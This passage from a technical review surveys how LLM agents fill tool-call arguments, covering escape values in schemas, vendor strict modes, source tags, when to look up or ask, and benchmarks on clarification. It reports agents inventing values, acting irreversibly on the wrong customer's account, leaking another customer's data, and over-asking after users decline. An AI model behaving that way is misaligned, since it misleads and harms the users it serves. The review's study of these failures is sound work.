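  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The evidence field comes before the fixed list because models write JSON from top to bottom. By the time the model reaches the list, it will have written either the customer's words or "none", and "none" should make `not_stated` more likely. GPT-5.5's accurate quote fields are some evidence that this order would help, but Qwen's tendency to note a shortfall and then pad anyway is some evidence against it. A developer would have to test both orders.

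Usman suggests writing a program to flag every required field that has a fixed list of values but no escape value. If the forms a model fills in and the final call use separate schemas, the program should check only the forms, because the final call is meant to have such fields.

### What current strict modes allow

Vendors offer constrained decoding for tool calls under names like "strict mode", and their rules about empty fields differ. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide requires strict schemas to list every field as required, so developers mark a field as optional by allowing null as one of its types. If a developer leaves out the `strict` setting in OpenAI's newer Responses API, the API tries to convert the schema to strict form and falls back to ordinary, best-effort calling if it can't. To let the model omit fields, the developer has to set `strict` to false.

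A field declared nullable may still reject null. In an example in OpenAI's *Structured outputs* guide, `unit` may be a string or null, but its list of allowed values contains only "F" and "C". The JSON Schema standard requires a value to satisfy both conditions, so a standard validator would reject null. Developers who copy the pattern should check that null is accepted. Adding an ordinary string such as `not_stated` to the list avoids the problem. The same guide warns that a model will try to follow the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, "which can result in hallucinations", and suggests telling the model that it may return empty parameters.

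Anthropic's strict mode allows both omitted fields and null, but its *Structured outputs* page limits a request to 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters with more than one type, counted across all its strict schemas. A nullable field has two types, so four pickup-sized records with every field nullable would reach the second limit. String escape values don't count towards it. For schemas that are too complex, the page advises making parameters required where possible and having Claude supply the default where a reasonable one exists. This advice is meant to help the schema compile, and it conflicts with *PhantomFill*'s findings unless the developer also adds an escape value. The controller could fill in the default just as easily, and the record would then show that nobody chose the value.

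Strict mode also differs between platforms in smaller ways. According to Cohere's *Tool use parameter types* page, each strict tool must have at least one required parameter, so a working record with only optional fields won't run there. In version 2.7.2 of Agno, a framework for building agents, strict mode makes a parameter required even if the developer declared it optional or gave it a default.

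Some APIs let the developer force the model to reply with a tool call, which prevents it from replying with a question. According to Anthropic's *Define tools* page, its newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, reject such requests. OpenAI still offers the setting. Forcing the final `book_pickup` call seems unwise on any model. Forcing an update to the working record does less harm, because its fields can stay empty.

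Leaving the choice to the model doesn't guarantee that it will ask. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* page gives an example in which a user asks "What's the weather?" and the model guesses New York when it calls the weather tool. The page describes Opus as much more likely than Sonnet to ask for the missing location. It gives no figures, but the difference is in the same direction as in *PhantomFill*.

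### Four reasons for a missing answer

Null can mean several things, and the agent should respond to each differently. The record therefore needs a state for each field as well as a value.

| State | Pickup example | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled | The customer hasn't mentioned a time of day | Looks for the value or asks |
| Declined | The customer won't say how many parcels there are | Stops asking, and offers another way to book |
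| Not applicable | The form has a gate code field, and the house has no gate | Skips the field |
| Default | The courier collects in the afternoon unless the customer objects | Uses the value and mentions it before booking |

If null is the only way to mark an empty field, the agent may ask a customer for the parcel count again after they've refused to give it. Empty strings and zeros are worse because they look like answers. A zero in `parcel_count` could mean that there are no parcels or that nobody has counted them. The developer also needs to declare any default. If the model picks "afternoon" because it sounds reasonable, the value is a hallucinated argument even if the record labels it a default.

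*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026), a document extraction benchmark, makes a similar distinction in its scoring between a field with a value, a field that is explicitly null, and a field absent from the output. It counts a hallucination if the correct answer is null and the model gives a value, and an omission if the document has a value and the model leaves the field out. If null and absence were scored alike, the scores wouldn't show whether a model had looked and found nothing or had skipped the field. Neither this benchmark nor any other study cited in this section tests whether extra states make models more honest, so the case for "declined" and "not applicable" rests on the information the controller needs.

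The same benchmark gives a reason to keep records small. On financial reports with 369 fields, none of six commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic produced valid output. Those models are about a year old, and few tools have anywhere near that many fields, but a developer might put every tool's fields into one large record. Using one record per intended call is safer.

### Source tags

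A source tag records whether a filled value came from the user, a lookup, an inference or a default. With these tags, code can check for hallucinated arguments, at least partly. A value with no tag should not appear in the final call. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of how agents record their actions, adds a security reason for tracking sources: a legitimate tool can become unsafe when its arguments come from an untrusted source.

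To build training data with tags like these, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SAP*, generated conversations in which every argument needed a declared source before it received a value. The source could be the starting state of the environment, an earlier tool result, an earlier user message, or something new from the user. Their software checked the first three kinds against what had happened or was due to appear in the conversation. If a declared source was unusable, the software took a value from elsewhere, tagged it as a fallback and recorded the failed source. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on this data competes with much larger ones on tool-use benchmarks, but that result doesn't measure what tags do in a live agent.

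A tag's reliability depends on what writes it. Code can write the "lookup" and "default" tags, because code performed the lookup or inserted the default. The "user" and "inference" tags rely on the model's account of its own output, and a model that invents a value can also invent its source. Requiring a quotation and searching for it in the conversation catches the most obvious cases but probably misses many others. In *Padding to k*, nearly half of the surplus entries produced when a minimum was shown passed a check that their text occurred in the document. For example, a search for "2" would succeed if the customer's address were "Flat 2", even if the customer never said how many parcels there were.

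A second model could check the tags, but it might also reject correct values. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models that judge tool arguments one at a time. Without a stated source, the judges often rejected correct values. They accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 percentage points less often than values visible in the conversation, even though the schema they were given contained the default. A separate model then wrote a note giving the expected value and its source. On 142 correct defaults where this note stated that the default applied, the four judges tested accepted between 73% and 88%.

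The danger appeared when they instead searched the history for each proposed value and showed the judges the surrounding text. That text matches the value even when the value is wrong. Three of the four judges each accepted between 28 and 49 of 59 wrong values, and the fourth accepted two. In the more successful method, the model that wrote the note never saw the proposed value. The same precaution should suit source tags. Without seeing the record, a second model could read the conversation and the field's description and state the value and its source. Its answer could then be compared with the record. This requires an extra model call, so it probably makes sense only for fields where a wrong value would cause serious problems, such as the pickup address.

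## Deciding whether to look a value up, infer it or ask

To fill an empty field in the working record, an agent can go through five questions in order:

1. Has the user stated the value?
2. Can a read-only lookup settle it? (Such a lookup changes nothing. Fetching the customer's saved addresses is an example.)
3. Does it follow from facts the agent already has?
4. Has the developer declared a default?
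5. Does only the user know?

The agent checks its sources in order and stops at the first one that gives exactly one value. It asks the customer only if none of them does. The example below applies this order to the request "Collect my parcels on Friday".

| Field | Stated | Lookup | Inference | Default | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| address | No | Two saved addresses | None | None | Ask which of the two |
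| date | "Friday" | Today's date | 2026-12-11 | Not needed | Fill |
| time_window | No | Free slots on Friday | None | None | Ask |
| parcel_count | "Parcels", so at least two | Unused shipping labels | None | None | Ask |

A lookup that doesn't determine a field's value can still improve the question. With the saved addresses, the agent can ask whether the parcels are at Mill Lane or Station Road instead of asking "Where are the parcels?" If the customer has three unused labels, the agent can ask whether all three parcels are going on Friday. If the courier has only the afternoon free, the agent can offer that instead of asking an open question, though the customer may prefer another day.

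Several studies support parts of this order, but none of them tests all five steps together.

### Looking before asking

An agent can find much of the information it lacks by using its tools. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified 19,022 steps from tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The missing information concerned the outside world in 89.1% of the steps and the user in 10.9%. The larger group includes company rules and whether an action is allowed, so these percentages are not shares of missing arguments.

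Both kinds of mistake occur in an airline example from the same paper. One agent sensibly asks what the customer prefers, but then asks for a ticket number it could have looked up with a tool. Another looks up the reservation and the available flights, but never asks what the customer means by "later" and books the wrong flight.

Sometimes the user doesn't know the answer. In a typical failure from *PersonaCUABench*, the agent asks which year the user means, and all four simulated users say 2025 or 2026. The website has data only for 2024, so all four runs fail. Checking the website before asking would have prevented this.

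Li and colleagues built a system that chooses between looking and asking by calculation. A model proposes $K$ readings of what the user wants (five in their calibration) and estimates, for each reading $k$, a probability distribution $p_k$ over the agent's next action. Let $\bar p$ be the average of these distributions and $H$ the entropy, which is zero when one action is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. The system then computes

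$$\mathrm{AU} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad \mathrm{EU} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k).$$

AU measures how much the action to take varies between readings of the request, so a high AU suggests asking the user. EU measures the uncertainty that remains within each reading, so a high EU suggests a lookup. The system asks the user if AU exceeds 0.25. Otherwise, it does a lookup if EU exceeds 0.20 and acts if it doesn't.

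Suppose three of five readings of the pickup request send the courier to Mill Lane and two to Station Road, and the agent is certain of the next call under each reading. EU is then zero and AU is about 0.67 (with natural logarithms), so the agent asks. If all five readings agree on Mill Lane but the agent can't tell whether the courier serves that street, AU is zero and EU is high, so it looks that up.

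This system decides whether to ask the user before it decides whether to look a value up, the reverse of the order above, because the right lookup may depend on what the user wants. For example, the courier's free slots may depend on the address, so the agent has to ask about the address before it can look up slots. But the agent can fetch the customer's saved addresses before asking anything, which makes the address question easier to answer. It seems best to try a lookup before asking about each field, and to order the fields by their dependencies.

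With Qwen3-8B, a small model, as the agent, average success over the retail and airline tasks was as follows.

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| No extra asking or looking | 17.4% |
| Looking only | 22.9% |
| Asking only | 25.2% |
| Both, with the model told to choose | 25.8% |
| Both, with the entropy calculation and a trained question writer | 28.2% |

Looking values up, without the system's other steps, gave a success rate of 30.0% on airline tasks but only 15.7% on retail tasks, slightly worse than doing nothing extra. The full system raised the success rate of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a stronger agent, from 37.1% to 48.2%. These figures measure completed tasks, so they don't show how many invented arguments the system prevented. There were also only 50 airline tasks.

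### What an agent may infer

A sound inference and a guess can look the same in a tool call. *Multi-Mission Tool Bench* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between them in the instructions for the model that planned the benchmark's reference conversations.

| The planner may deduce | The planner may not deduce |
|---|---|
| A date or time, from the current time | A timestamp (a time in machine format), from an ordinary time |
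| A country's ISO code, from its name | An ID, from a name |
| Approximate coordinates, from a place name | The rest of an incomplete value, such as an IP address given as "192.22" |

Under this rule, the agent may convert "Friday" to 2026-12-11 but may not infer an address ID from "Mill Lane". The distinction is mostly a good one, because country codes follow a public convention that a model has seen many times, while a company's database assigns IDs arbitrarily, which leaves the model nothing to infer them from.

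The other entries need some adjustment. A timestamp can be calculated from a date, a time and a time zone, so the ban probably reflects doubts about the model's arithmetic. Ordinary program code can do the conversion. Approximate coordinates are fine for a weather forecast but not for directing a courier's van. Under its instructions, the planner should ask the user for an ID it can't deduce, but few customers know a product's ID, so the agent should use a tool to find the ID from the name if one is available.

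Models did poorly at this judgement. On tasks that required a question before the tool call, OpenAI's o1 scored highest at 45.7%, GPT-4o scored 35.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. All three models are now about two years old.

Deciding whether to infer a value from a user's habits is harder. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a phone, counts a missing detail as inferable if the user's history contains consistent evidence for it, such as a dominant pattern. It counts details specific to the current occasion as available only by asking the user. By design, each missing detail has exactly one correct source.

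Suppose the customer has two saved addresses, and their last eight pickups were all from Mill Lane. Mill Lane is likely, but the customer presumably saved the other address for a reason and could need it this time. The agent can use the pickup history to ask a shorter question ("From Mill Lane, as usual?"), but not to fill in the address without asking.

### When the evidence is good enough to act

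Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, offer a precise standard for when an agent may act, based on presupposition theory, the part of linguistics that studies what speakers take for granted. A user who says "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits the description.

Let $\sigma$ be the set of all states of the world that are consistent with what the agent has seen, and let a claim $\varphi$ be the set of states in which it is true. The agent may act if every claim behind the action meets at least one of three conditions:

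- **Settled:** $\sigma \subseteq \varphi$, so the claim holds in every state the evidence allows. A search that lists all matches and returns one reservation settles the claim about Sophia Silva.
- **Resolved:** the agent has put the claim to the user as an open matter, and the user has decided it or explicitly authorised the action anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent has told the user about the claim while the action can still be undone.

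Under this standard, a claim that is 95% likely is still open, so the agent has to look, ask or disclose however small the risk. The methods in a later section, which weigh the value of a question against the drawbacks of asking it, would sometimes let the agent proceed.

The disclosure standard is more permissive. Zhao and colleagues wrote it for claims that the user's request relies on, but it also fits values that the agent supplies. Under it, an agent could book a morning slot, tell the customer that it picked the time itself, and offer to change it. "Morning" would still be a hallucinated argument, but the customer could correct it.

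Agents don't yet seem to tell users about ambiguity reliably enough for this. When the researchers gave 13 agents an action that could be undone, several that had held back became more willing to act. Twelve of the 13 acted when a search counted a second match, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the second match to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

### One matching record or two

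Zhao and colleagues tested how agents behave when more than one record fits the request. They wrote 16 task templates, each with a search tool, a tool for opening a record and an irreversible action such as cancelling a reservation. The system prompt stated only the agent's role. They tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors and three newer models, which were the latest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026. They ran each agent 80 times in nearly every condition. The table shows how often each agent acted without first asking the user.

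| What the search returns | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 sol | GPT-6 astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only match | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| First of two matches, nothing else | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| First of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
| First of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| First of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
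| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, even the newer models nearly always acted on a record that might have been the wrong one. This is understandable because the tool's description resembled that of a tool that lists every match.

A better prompt can't solve this. Suppose two customers are called Sophia Silva, one with a single reservation and the other with two, and the agent's search returns one reservation for each. Because the agent sees the same result in both cases, it will act without asking equally often in both. A line in the prompt telling it to ask when several records match may make it more cautious, but equally so with both customers. If the prompt makes it ask everyone, the customer with one reservation gets an unneeded question. To ask only the customer with two, the agent needs a lookup that returns different results for the two customers.

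Zhao and colleagues prove this for any lookups whose results have the same distribution in both cases. If the results differ slightly, the agent's behaviour can differ only slightly. The proof also covers a second model that checks the call and a gate in the program code, provided that they use only information already available to the agent.

When only one record fit, a prompt line telling agents to ask if more than one did lowered the rate of acting by more than 20 percentage points for 23 of the 36 earlier agents. But when the search returned only the first match, no agent's rate of acting differed by more than 9 points between cases with one matching record and cases with two. The newer models responded similarly to the note. They rarely acted when it warned of other matches, but they acted just as rarely (4% to 13% of the time) when no other match existed.

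When the search revealed a second match by showing a count, the prompt line reduced how often the earlier agents acted from 54% to 9%, though many of them also stopped acting on clear requests.

The difference between a count and a full list may come from whether the agent looks further. Earlier agents acted in 8.4% of runs (72 of 855) when they opened the counted record first, and in 73.9% (1,496 of 2,025) when they didn't. The agents chose whether to open it, so general caution could explain part of the gap. The three newer models opened it every time. More reasoning also helped gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Raising its reasoning setting from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%. It still acted in 96% of runs when there was only one record.

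A user's statement can be wrong too, so a stated value sometimes needs a lookup. In another set of tasks, the user made a false claim along with the request, such as asking the agent to delete a folder and saying it was empty when a tool result showed one item in it. Earlier agents that reliably acted on true claims went ahead in 28% of these runs, compared with 67% when the user made no claim, so the claim seems to have prompted them to check. The false claim "There is only one flight reservation for Sophia Silva" had the opposite effect. Agents that reliably acted on a single record cancelled 78% of the time when they saw a count of two, up from 65% without the claim. The newer models never acted on a false claim of either kind.

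A gate that requires a single matching record before each action works when the lookup shows all the candidates. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Babu and Indukuri (2026) tested five models on 60 tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when several people have that name. Ordinary agents always chose the right tool but acted on the wrong person, document or account in 24% to 26% of runs. With the gate, this never happened. That result is nearly guaranteed, because the gate makes the agent stop whenever more than one candidate is plausible. These stops also meant that the agents completed fewer tasks directly.

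### Two customers with the same name

The first-match problem also exists in tau-bench. Its retail tasks include a tool that finds a customer by name and zip code and returns the first match. No two of the benchmark's 500 customers share both a name and a zip code, so the flaw never shows. Zhao and colleagues added a customer with a matching name and zip code to 87 of the tasks and ran 13 earlier agents with several versions of the tool. A model played the customer, and in the runs below it could give the customer's street address if asked.

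| What the lookup does | Changes to the wrong account | Leaks of the other customer's data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool, no second customer | Not possible | Not possible | 66.0% |
| Returns the first match, which is the wrong customer | 25.8% | 92.0% | 11.8% |
| Returns the first match, averaged over both orders | 12.9% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Returns both matches | 4.2% | 30.1% | 54.9% |
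| Returns both, with the streets partly hidden | 0.9% | 7.6% | 64.5% |
| Returns an account only if the street matches | 0% | 0% | 66.5% |

When the tool returned only the first of two matching customers and it was the wrong one, agents changed that person's account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose account it was. In runs where the customer had no street address to give, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the wrong account in 11 of 40 conversations and GPT-6.1 sol in 7 of 40. Neither model changed a wrong account when the tool returned both matches.

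Showing the agent both customers creates a privacy problem, because it reads both profiles to tell them apart and may repeat what it finds. Hiding the house numbers helped, but in nearly two thirds of the conversations the researchers could check, the agent revealed the other customer's street by asking the customer to choose between two streets.

The street check avoids both problems. If two customers match, the tool returns an error requiring a street address, and the agent asks for one. The two zeros follow from the design as long as the customer knows the address and tells the truth, so the useful finding is that the agent still completed tasks. Zhao and colleagues didn't test customers who lie or don't know the street. Anyone else who knows the address would pass too, so a real shop would still need to verify the customer's identity.

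In a survey of 418 lookup tools, only four, including tau-bench's, clearly return one match when several records could fit. A more common fault was cutting off long results without any notice. Excluding benchmark tools, about two in five of the tools with a limit did this, but nearly all of them returned at least ten records, enough to show two customers with the same name. In most cases, the underlying service had reported that there were more results, and the tool's own code dropped that information.

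For the courier, the address lookup should therefore return every saved address, or at least the number of them. If it returned only Mill Lane, the record would show a filled field with the source tag "lookup". The van could then go to the wrong house, even though the tag was accurate and the agent had invented nothing.

### Copying values from earlier results

Once a lookup has found the right value, the agent still has to pass it into the next call. *Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces ParamBench, a benchmark that tests this and other difficulties in filling arguments. Its 1,022 tasks are based on 81 cloud-networking APIs and are graded from 1 to 5 according to how deeply the arguments are nested, whether one field's value affects another, and how many values come from earlier results. The benchmark supplies the tool's name and the earlier results, so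 the model only has to fill in the arguments.

One of the hardest tasks asks for a database's performance between 03:00 and 09:00 Beijing time. The model has to copy the database ID from an earlier result, work out the names of three performance measures from the user's description, and convert the times to UTC, which moves the start to the previous day.

After seeing three examples, the frontier models did as follows on the test set. The field score gives partial credit for each correct field.

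| Model | Whole call correct | Field score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 80.9 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 39.2% | 65.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 38.9% | 78.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.5% | 78.5 |

So most fields were right, but most calls had at least one mistake. The scoring is also strict. In the database example, the expected start time is 19:00 UTC, but an earlier result lists the trouble as starting at 19:02, and a model that used 19:02 would fail the whole call. Newer versions of these models have since come out.

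In a preliminary check of seven frontier models, only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. Yu and colleagues report that a frequent error is taking the wrong field from an earlier result or the wrong item from a list. Such a value is misread rather than hallucinated, but a schema check doesn't catch it. Searching the earlier results for the value doesn't catch it either, because the value does appear there.

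A simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity may give some warning, just before the model writes a value, that the value will be wrong. Given a random correct value and a random wrong one, it rated the correct one higher 98.6% of the time. On a different benchmark this fell to 77.0%, so developers would have to train a classifier for each use. They would also need access to the model's internals, which commercial APIs don't usually give.

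A simpler precaution is to have code, rather than the model, copy IDs into the tool call. When the address lookup returns two saved addresses, the controller can store each one with its ID. If the customer says "Mill Lane", the model picks that address and the code puts its ID into the call. The model could still pick the wrong address, but it couldn't mistype or invent an ID. None of these studies tested this arrangement.

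## Getting the model to ask: prompting and training

When the agent can't determine a field's value from any source, it has to ask the customer. Models often don't ask, sometimes even when they recognize that something is unclear.

### Noticing without asking

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions from an existing dataset. The dataset's annotators had labelled 575 of these questions ambiguous and 425 clear. For example, "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous because there are film versions from 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one test the models only had to answer each question, and in another they had to judge whether it was ambiguous. A separate model identified which answers from the first test contained a clarification question. The table shows six of the ten models.

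| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions on which it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |

None of the ten models asked about more than 5% of the ambiguous questions. Judging by the second column of figures, though, the "knowing" in the title slightly overstates how well the models recognized ambiguity. GPT-4.1 also judged more than half of the clear questions ambiguous, and Qwen2.5-14B hardly distinguished between the two kinds. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged ambiguous questions to be ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones, but still almost never asked. Answering a factual question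 on one reading usually does little harm, so these rates are less worrying than they would be for a booking.

Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question. Average accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 46% to 55%, but the models asked for clarification even less often. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rate fell from 4.9% to 2.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 2.3% to 0.3%. An agent that looks things up before asking may have the same problem, because the results could make an incomplete request seem answerable. In the tests with two matching reservations described above, however, agents held back far more often when the search returned both. The effect probably depends on whether the retrieved material exposes or hides the ambiguity.

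*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models beyond the first turn of a conversation. It paired each of 1,020 ambiguous requests with a clarification question and simulated six kinds of reply to each question, which produced 6,120 dialogues. At every turn, the model had to choose between asking and answering. The models correctly chose to ask on 53% to 89% of the opening requests. The next table shows how often four of them chose correctly after the user's first reply.

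| Model | Precise reply (should answer) | Vague reply (should ask again) | Refusal to clarify (should answer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.6% | 36.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.2% | 81.9% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.7% | 95.5% | 14.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 94.8% | 35.6% |

Luo and colleagues' conclusion that models ask too little fits Qwen2.5-7B but not Gemini and Claude, which kept asking most of the time, even when the user had just refused to say more. Some of the questions asked after a precise reply may have been reasonable, since the benchmark doesn't list the details each request needs, and an answer about one detail can leave another open.

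The paper also reports that accuracy drops sharply as a conversation goes on. GPT-4.1's accuracy falls from 77.7% on the first turn to 56.9% on the second and 55.9% on the third. These scores appear to be cumulative. For all ten models, the second-turn score is within one percentage point of the first-turn score multiplied by the model's average accuracy on the second turn alone (for GPT-4.1, 77.7% × 72.1% = 56.0%). A cumulative score cannot rise, so most of GPT-4.1's drop is weak evidence of how it behaves later in a conversation. Qwen2.5-7B did get much worse, from 87.4% on the first turn to 57.9% on the second alone.

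### A check before every call

The cheapest remedy is to tell the model to look for gaps. Wang and colleagues did this with Ask-when-Needed, a prompt that adds a step before each tool call:

1. The model receives the user's request together with the API's documentation.
2. It compares them and decides whether the request supplies everything the API requires.
3. If something is missing or looks wrong, it asks the user. If none of the available APIs can do the job, it says so.
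4. It makes no call until it has all the necessary information.

The prompt also contains worked examples for different kinds of faulty request.

Wang and colleagues tested the prompt on requests they had made faulty by hand, each with a prepared clarification question and answer. A simulated user gave the prepared answer if the model's question was close enough in meaning to the prepared one, and otherwise apologised and gave no information. The baselines were two common ways of prompting an agent. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model write out its reasoning before acting, and DFSDT, a form of tree search, lets it abandon one line of action and try another.

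The table shows results for chain-of-thought prompting on requests with missing information, first without Ask-when-Needed and then with it. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

| Model | Asked the right question | Made the right calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74% → 94% | 48% → 62% |
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% |
| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% |
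| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% → 54% | 26% → 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 22% → 86% | 18% → 40% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74% → 74% | 36% → 44% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, had hardly ever asked without the prompt. Their calls improved the most, together with Claude's.

### Why a good question doesn't ensure a correct call

With the prompt, GPT-4o asked the right question for 90% of the requests and made the right calls for 58%. So for at least 32% of the requests, it asked the right question but still got a call wrong.

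Part of the reason is that the tasks are hard even when nothing is missing. On 200 complete requests from the same source, GPT-4o reached the right final answer only 54% of the time without the prompt. A clarification question can at best turn an incomplete request into a complete one, so it can't do much about the other 46%.

The scoring is also more lenient on questions than on calls. A question counts as correct whenever the model asks it, even after a wrong call, while the calls count only if the model makes every expected one with the right arguments. After the user replies, the model still has to put the answer in the right field and fill in the others correctly, which, as ParamBench showed, models often fail to do.

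Without the prompt, o3-mini never asked a question but still made the right calls for 16% of the requests, which Wang and colleagues credit to the reasoning abilities of such models. The model may have been able to infer some of the missing values, but others were probably lucky guesses, which are still hallucinated arguments. The benchmark can't distinguish inference from guessing, so GPT-4o's rise from 48% to 58% doesn't measure how much less it fabricated.

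With Ask-when-Needed and chain-of-thought prompting, the eight models averaged between 0.16 and 0.66 irrelevant or repeated questions per request with missing information. All eight asked more of them with the tree search (Gemini 1.5 Flash averaged 5.34), possibly because a model that goes back and starts again may repeat its question. There are no counts for the baselines, so it's unclear how many of these questions the prompt caused.

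Wang and colleagues also ran the prompt on the 200 complete requests.

| Model | Right final answer without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64% | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60% | 64% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36% | 40% |

They conclude that the prompt doesn't affect performance on clear requests. That seems fair for success, since the three-point difference is only six requests. But they didn't report how many unneeded questions the models asked on these requests, and an agent can annoy a customer with several questions and still get the booking right.

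### Prompting with a record

Luo and colleagues' ClarifyAgent uses prompts to make a model keep a record during the conversation. One prompt extracts values from the dialogue and marks each slot as filled, unfilled or in conflict. The "in conflict" state would be a useful addition to the pickup record, for example if a customer asks for Friday and later mentions the weekend. Another prompt has the model guess what kind of user it has, and a third has it decide whether to ask or answer.

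On the second turn of the benchmark's dialogues, ClarifyAgent raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 57.9% to 88.0% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 71.2% to 88.4%. Chain-of-thought prompting alone gave 66.4% and 64.7%. ClarifyAgent runs the model five times per turn, but a majority vote over five ordinary runs gave only 62.9% and 72.4%, so the extra computation doesn't explain the gain.

The test favours ClarifyAgent, because the system guesses each user's type from the same six types that Luo and colleagues used to generate the dialogues. Without this guess, Qwen's accuracy was 81.5%, still a large improvement. Without the step that extracts values and marks the slots, it was 82.1%. Luo and colleagues didn't test the system without the component that stores the slots from turn to turn. ClarifyAgent also made Qwen ask more unneeded questions, which lowered its accuracy after precise replies from 96.6%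 to 85.3%.

### Four possible responses

Training a model to ask requires examples of what to do when a tool call isn't appropriate. When2Call, by Ross and colleagues, frames this as a choice between four responses: calling a tool, asking a follow-up question, saying that the request can't be met, and answering directly. All the questions need a tool, for instance because they concern live data, so a direct answer is always made up.

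Of the 3,652 test questions, 1,062 lack a required value, so choosing the tool call for one of these means inventing the value. Ross and colleagues compare the probabilities the model assigns to four prepared responses instead of having it write its own. This makes the results easy to reproduce but doesn't show what the model would have written.

Training on examples of this kind improved a 4-billion-parameter model's choices but made it worse at ordinary tool calls. An 8-billion-parameter model mostly avoided this decline.

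| 8-billion-parameter model | Score on When2Call | Accuracy on ordinary calls | Chose a call with no tools available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool-calling data | 31.9 | 62.2% | 19% |
| Fine-tuning with When2Call examples | 49.4 | 57.5% | 7.0% |
| Preference training on When2Call examples | 52.4 | 62.5% | 1.2% |

Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the right response, while preference training uses pairs of right and wrong responses. The choice of pairs may explain why preference training preserved the model's ability to make ordinary tool calls. In half of the pairs, the right response was a correct call and the wrong one was a faulty version of it, for example with a required argument removed or a value changed, so the model was trained to make calls as well as to withhold them.

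### Training on requests with deleted values

In *ASKTOACT*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a much larger training set from an existing collection of requests paired with correct tool calls. A correct call lists every value the user originally gave, so if a program deletes one from the request, the right answer to the clarification question is already known. They removed some values completely and replaced others with something vaguer, such as "some food" for "fried chicken". Some requests lost one value, some lost several, and some stayed complete. After automatic filtering and human checks, the set had 35,261 requests.

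They then generated a conversation for each training request. In each conversation, the assistant first notes which fields of each planned call have values and which don't. It then asks for the missing values one at a time, confirms each answer, and makes the calls at the end. The notes serve much the same purpose as the working record, but they are ordinary text in the conversation, and no code checks them.

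About 30% of the training conversations also contained a deliberate mistake followed by a correction. For example, the assistant asks where the user wants to be dropped off, apologises because the user has already told it, and asks about something that is missing. Other mistakes were vague, irrelevant or repeated questions, and failing to ask about everything that was missing. Special markers surrounded each mistake, and training ignored the text between them, so the model learned to correct the mistakes without learning to make them.

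Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on this data and tested it with simulated users. The parameter score in the table measures how many values in the final calls were correct, with penalties for missing and extra values.

| Model | Missing values recovered | Parameter score | Missing values recovered, unseen APIs | Parameter score, unseen APIs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 55.5% | 57.5 | 64.8% | 61.9 |
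| AskToAct, light training | 57.7% | 68.7 | 68.9% | 64.8 |
| AskToAct, full training | 63.9% | 73.1 | 69.9% | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 64.8% | 67.7 | 72.4% | 69.6 |
| xLAM-7B | 0.3% | 4.6 | 0.3% | 5.4 |

The fully trained model recovered only about 8 percentage points more of the missing values than the untrained model, while its parameter score was almost 16 points higher. Tool selection also improved by about 15 points, so much of the benefit probably came from better tool use in general. The trained model completed a solution for 97% of requests but recovered less than two thirds of the missing values. In many of its calls, the model must have invented, inferred or omitted a value, and the scores don't distinguish between these cases.

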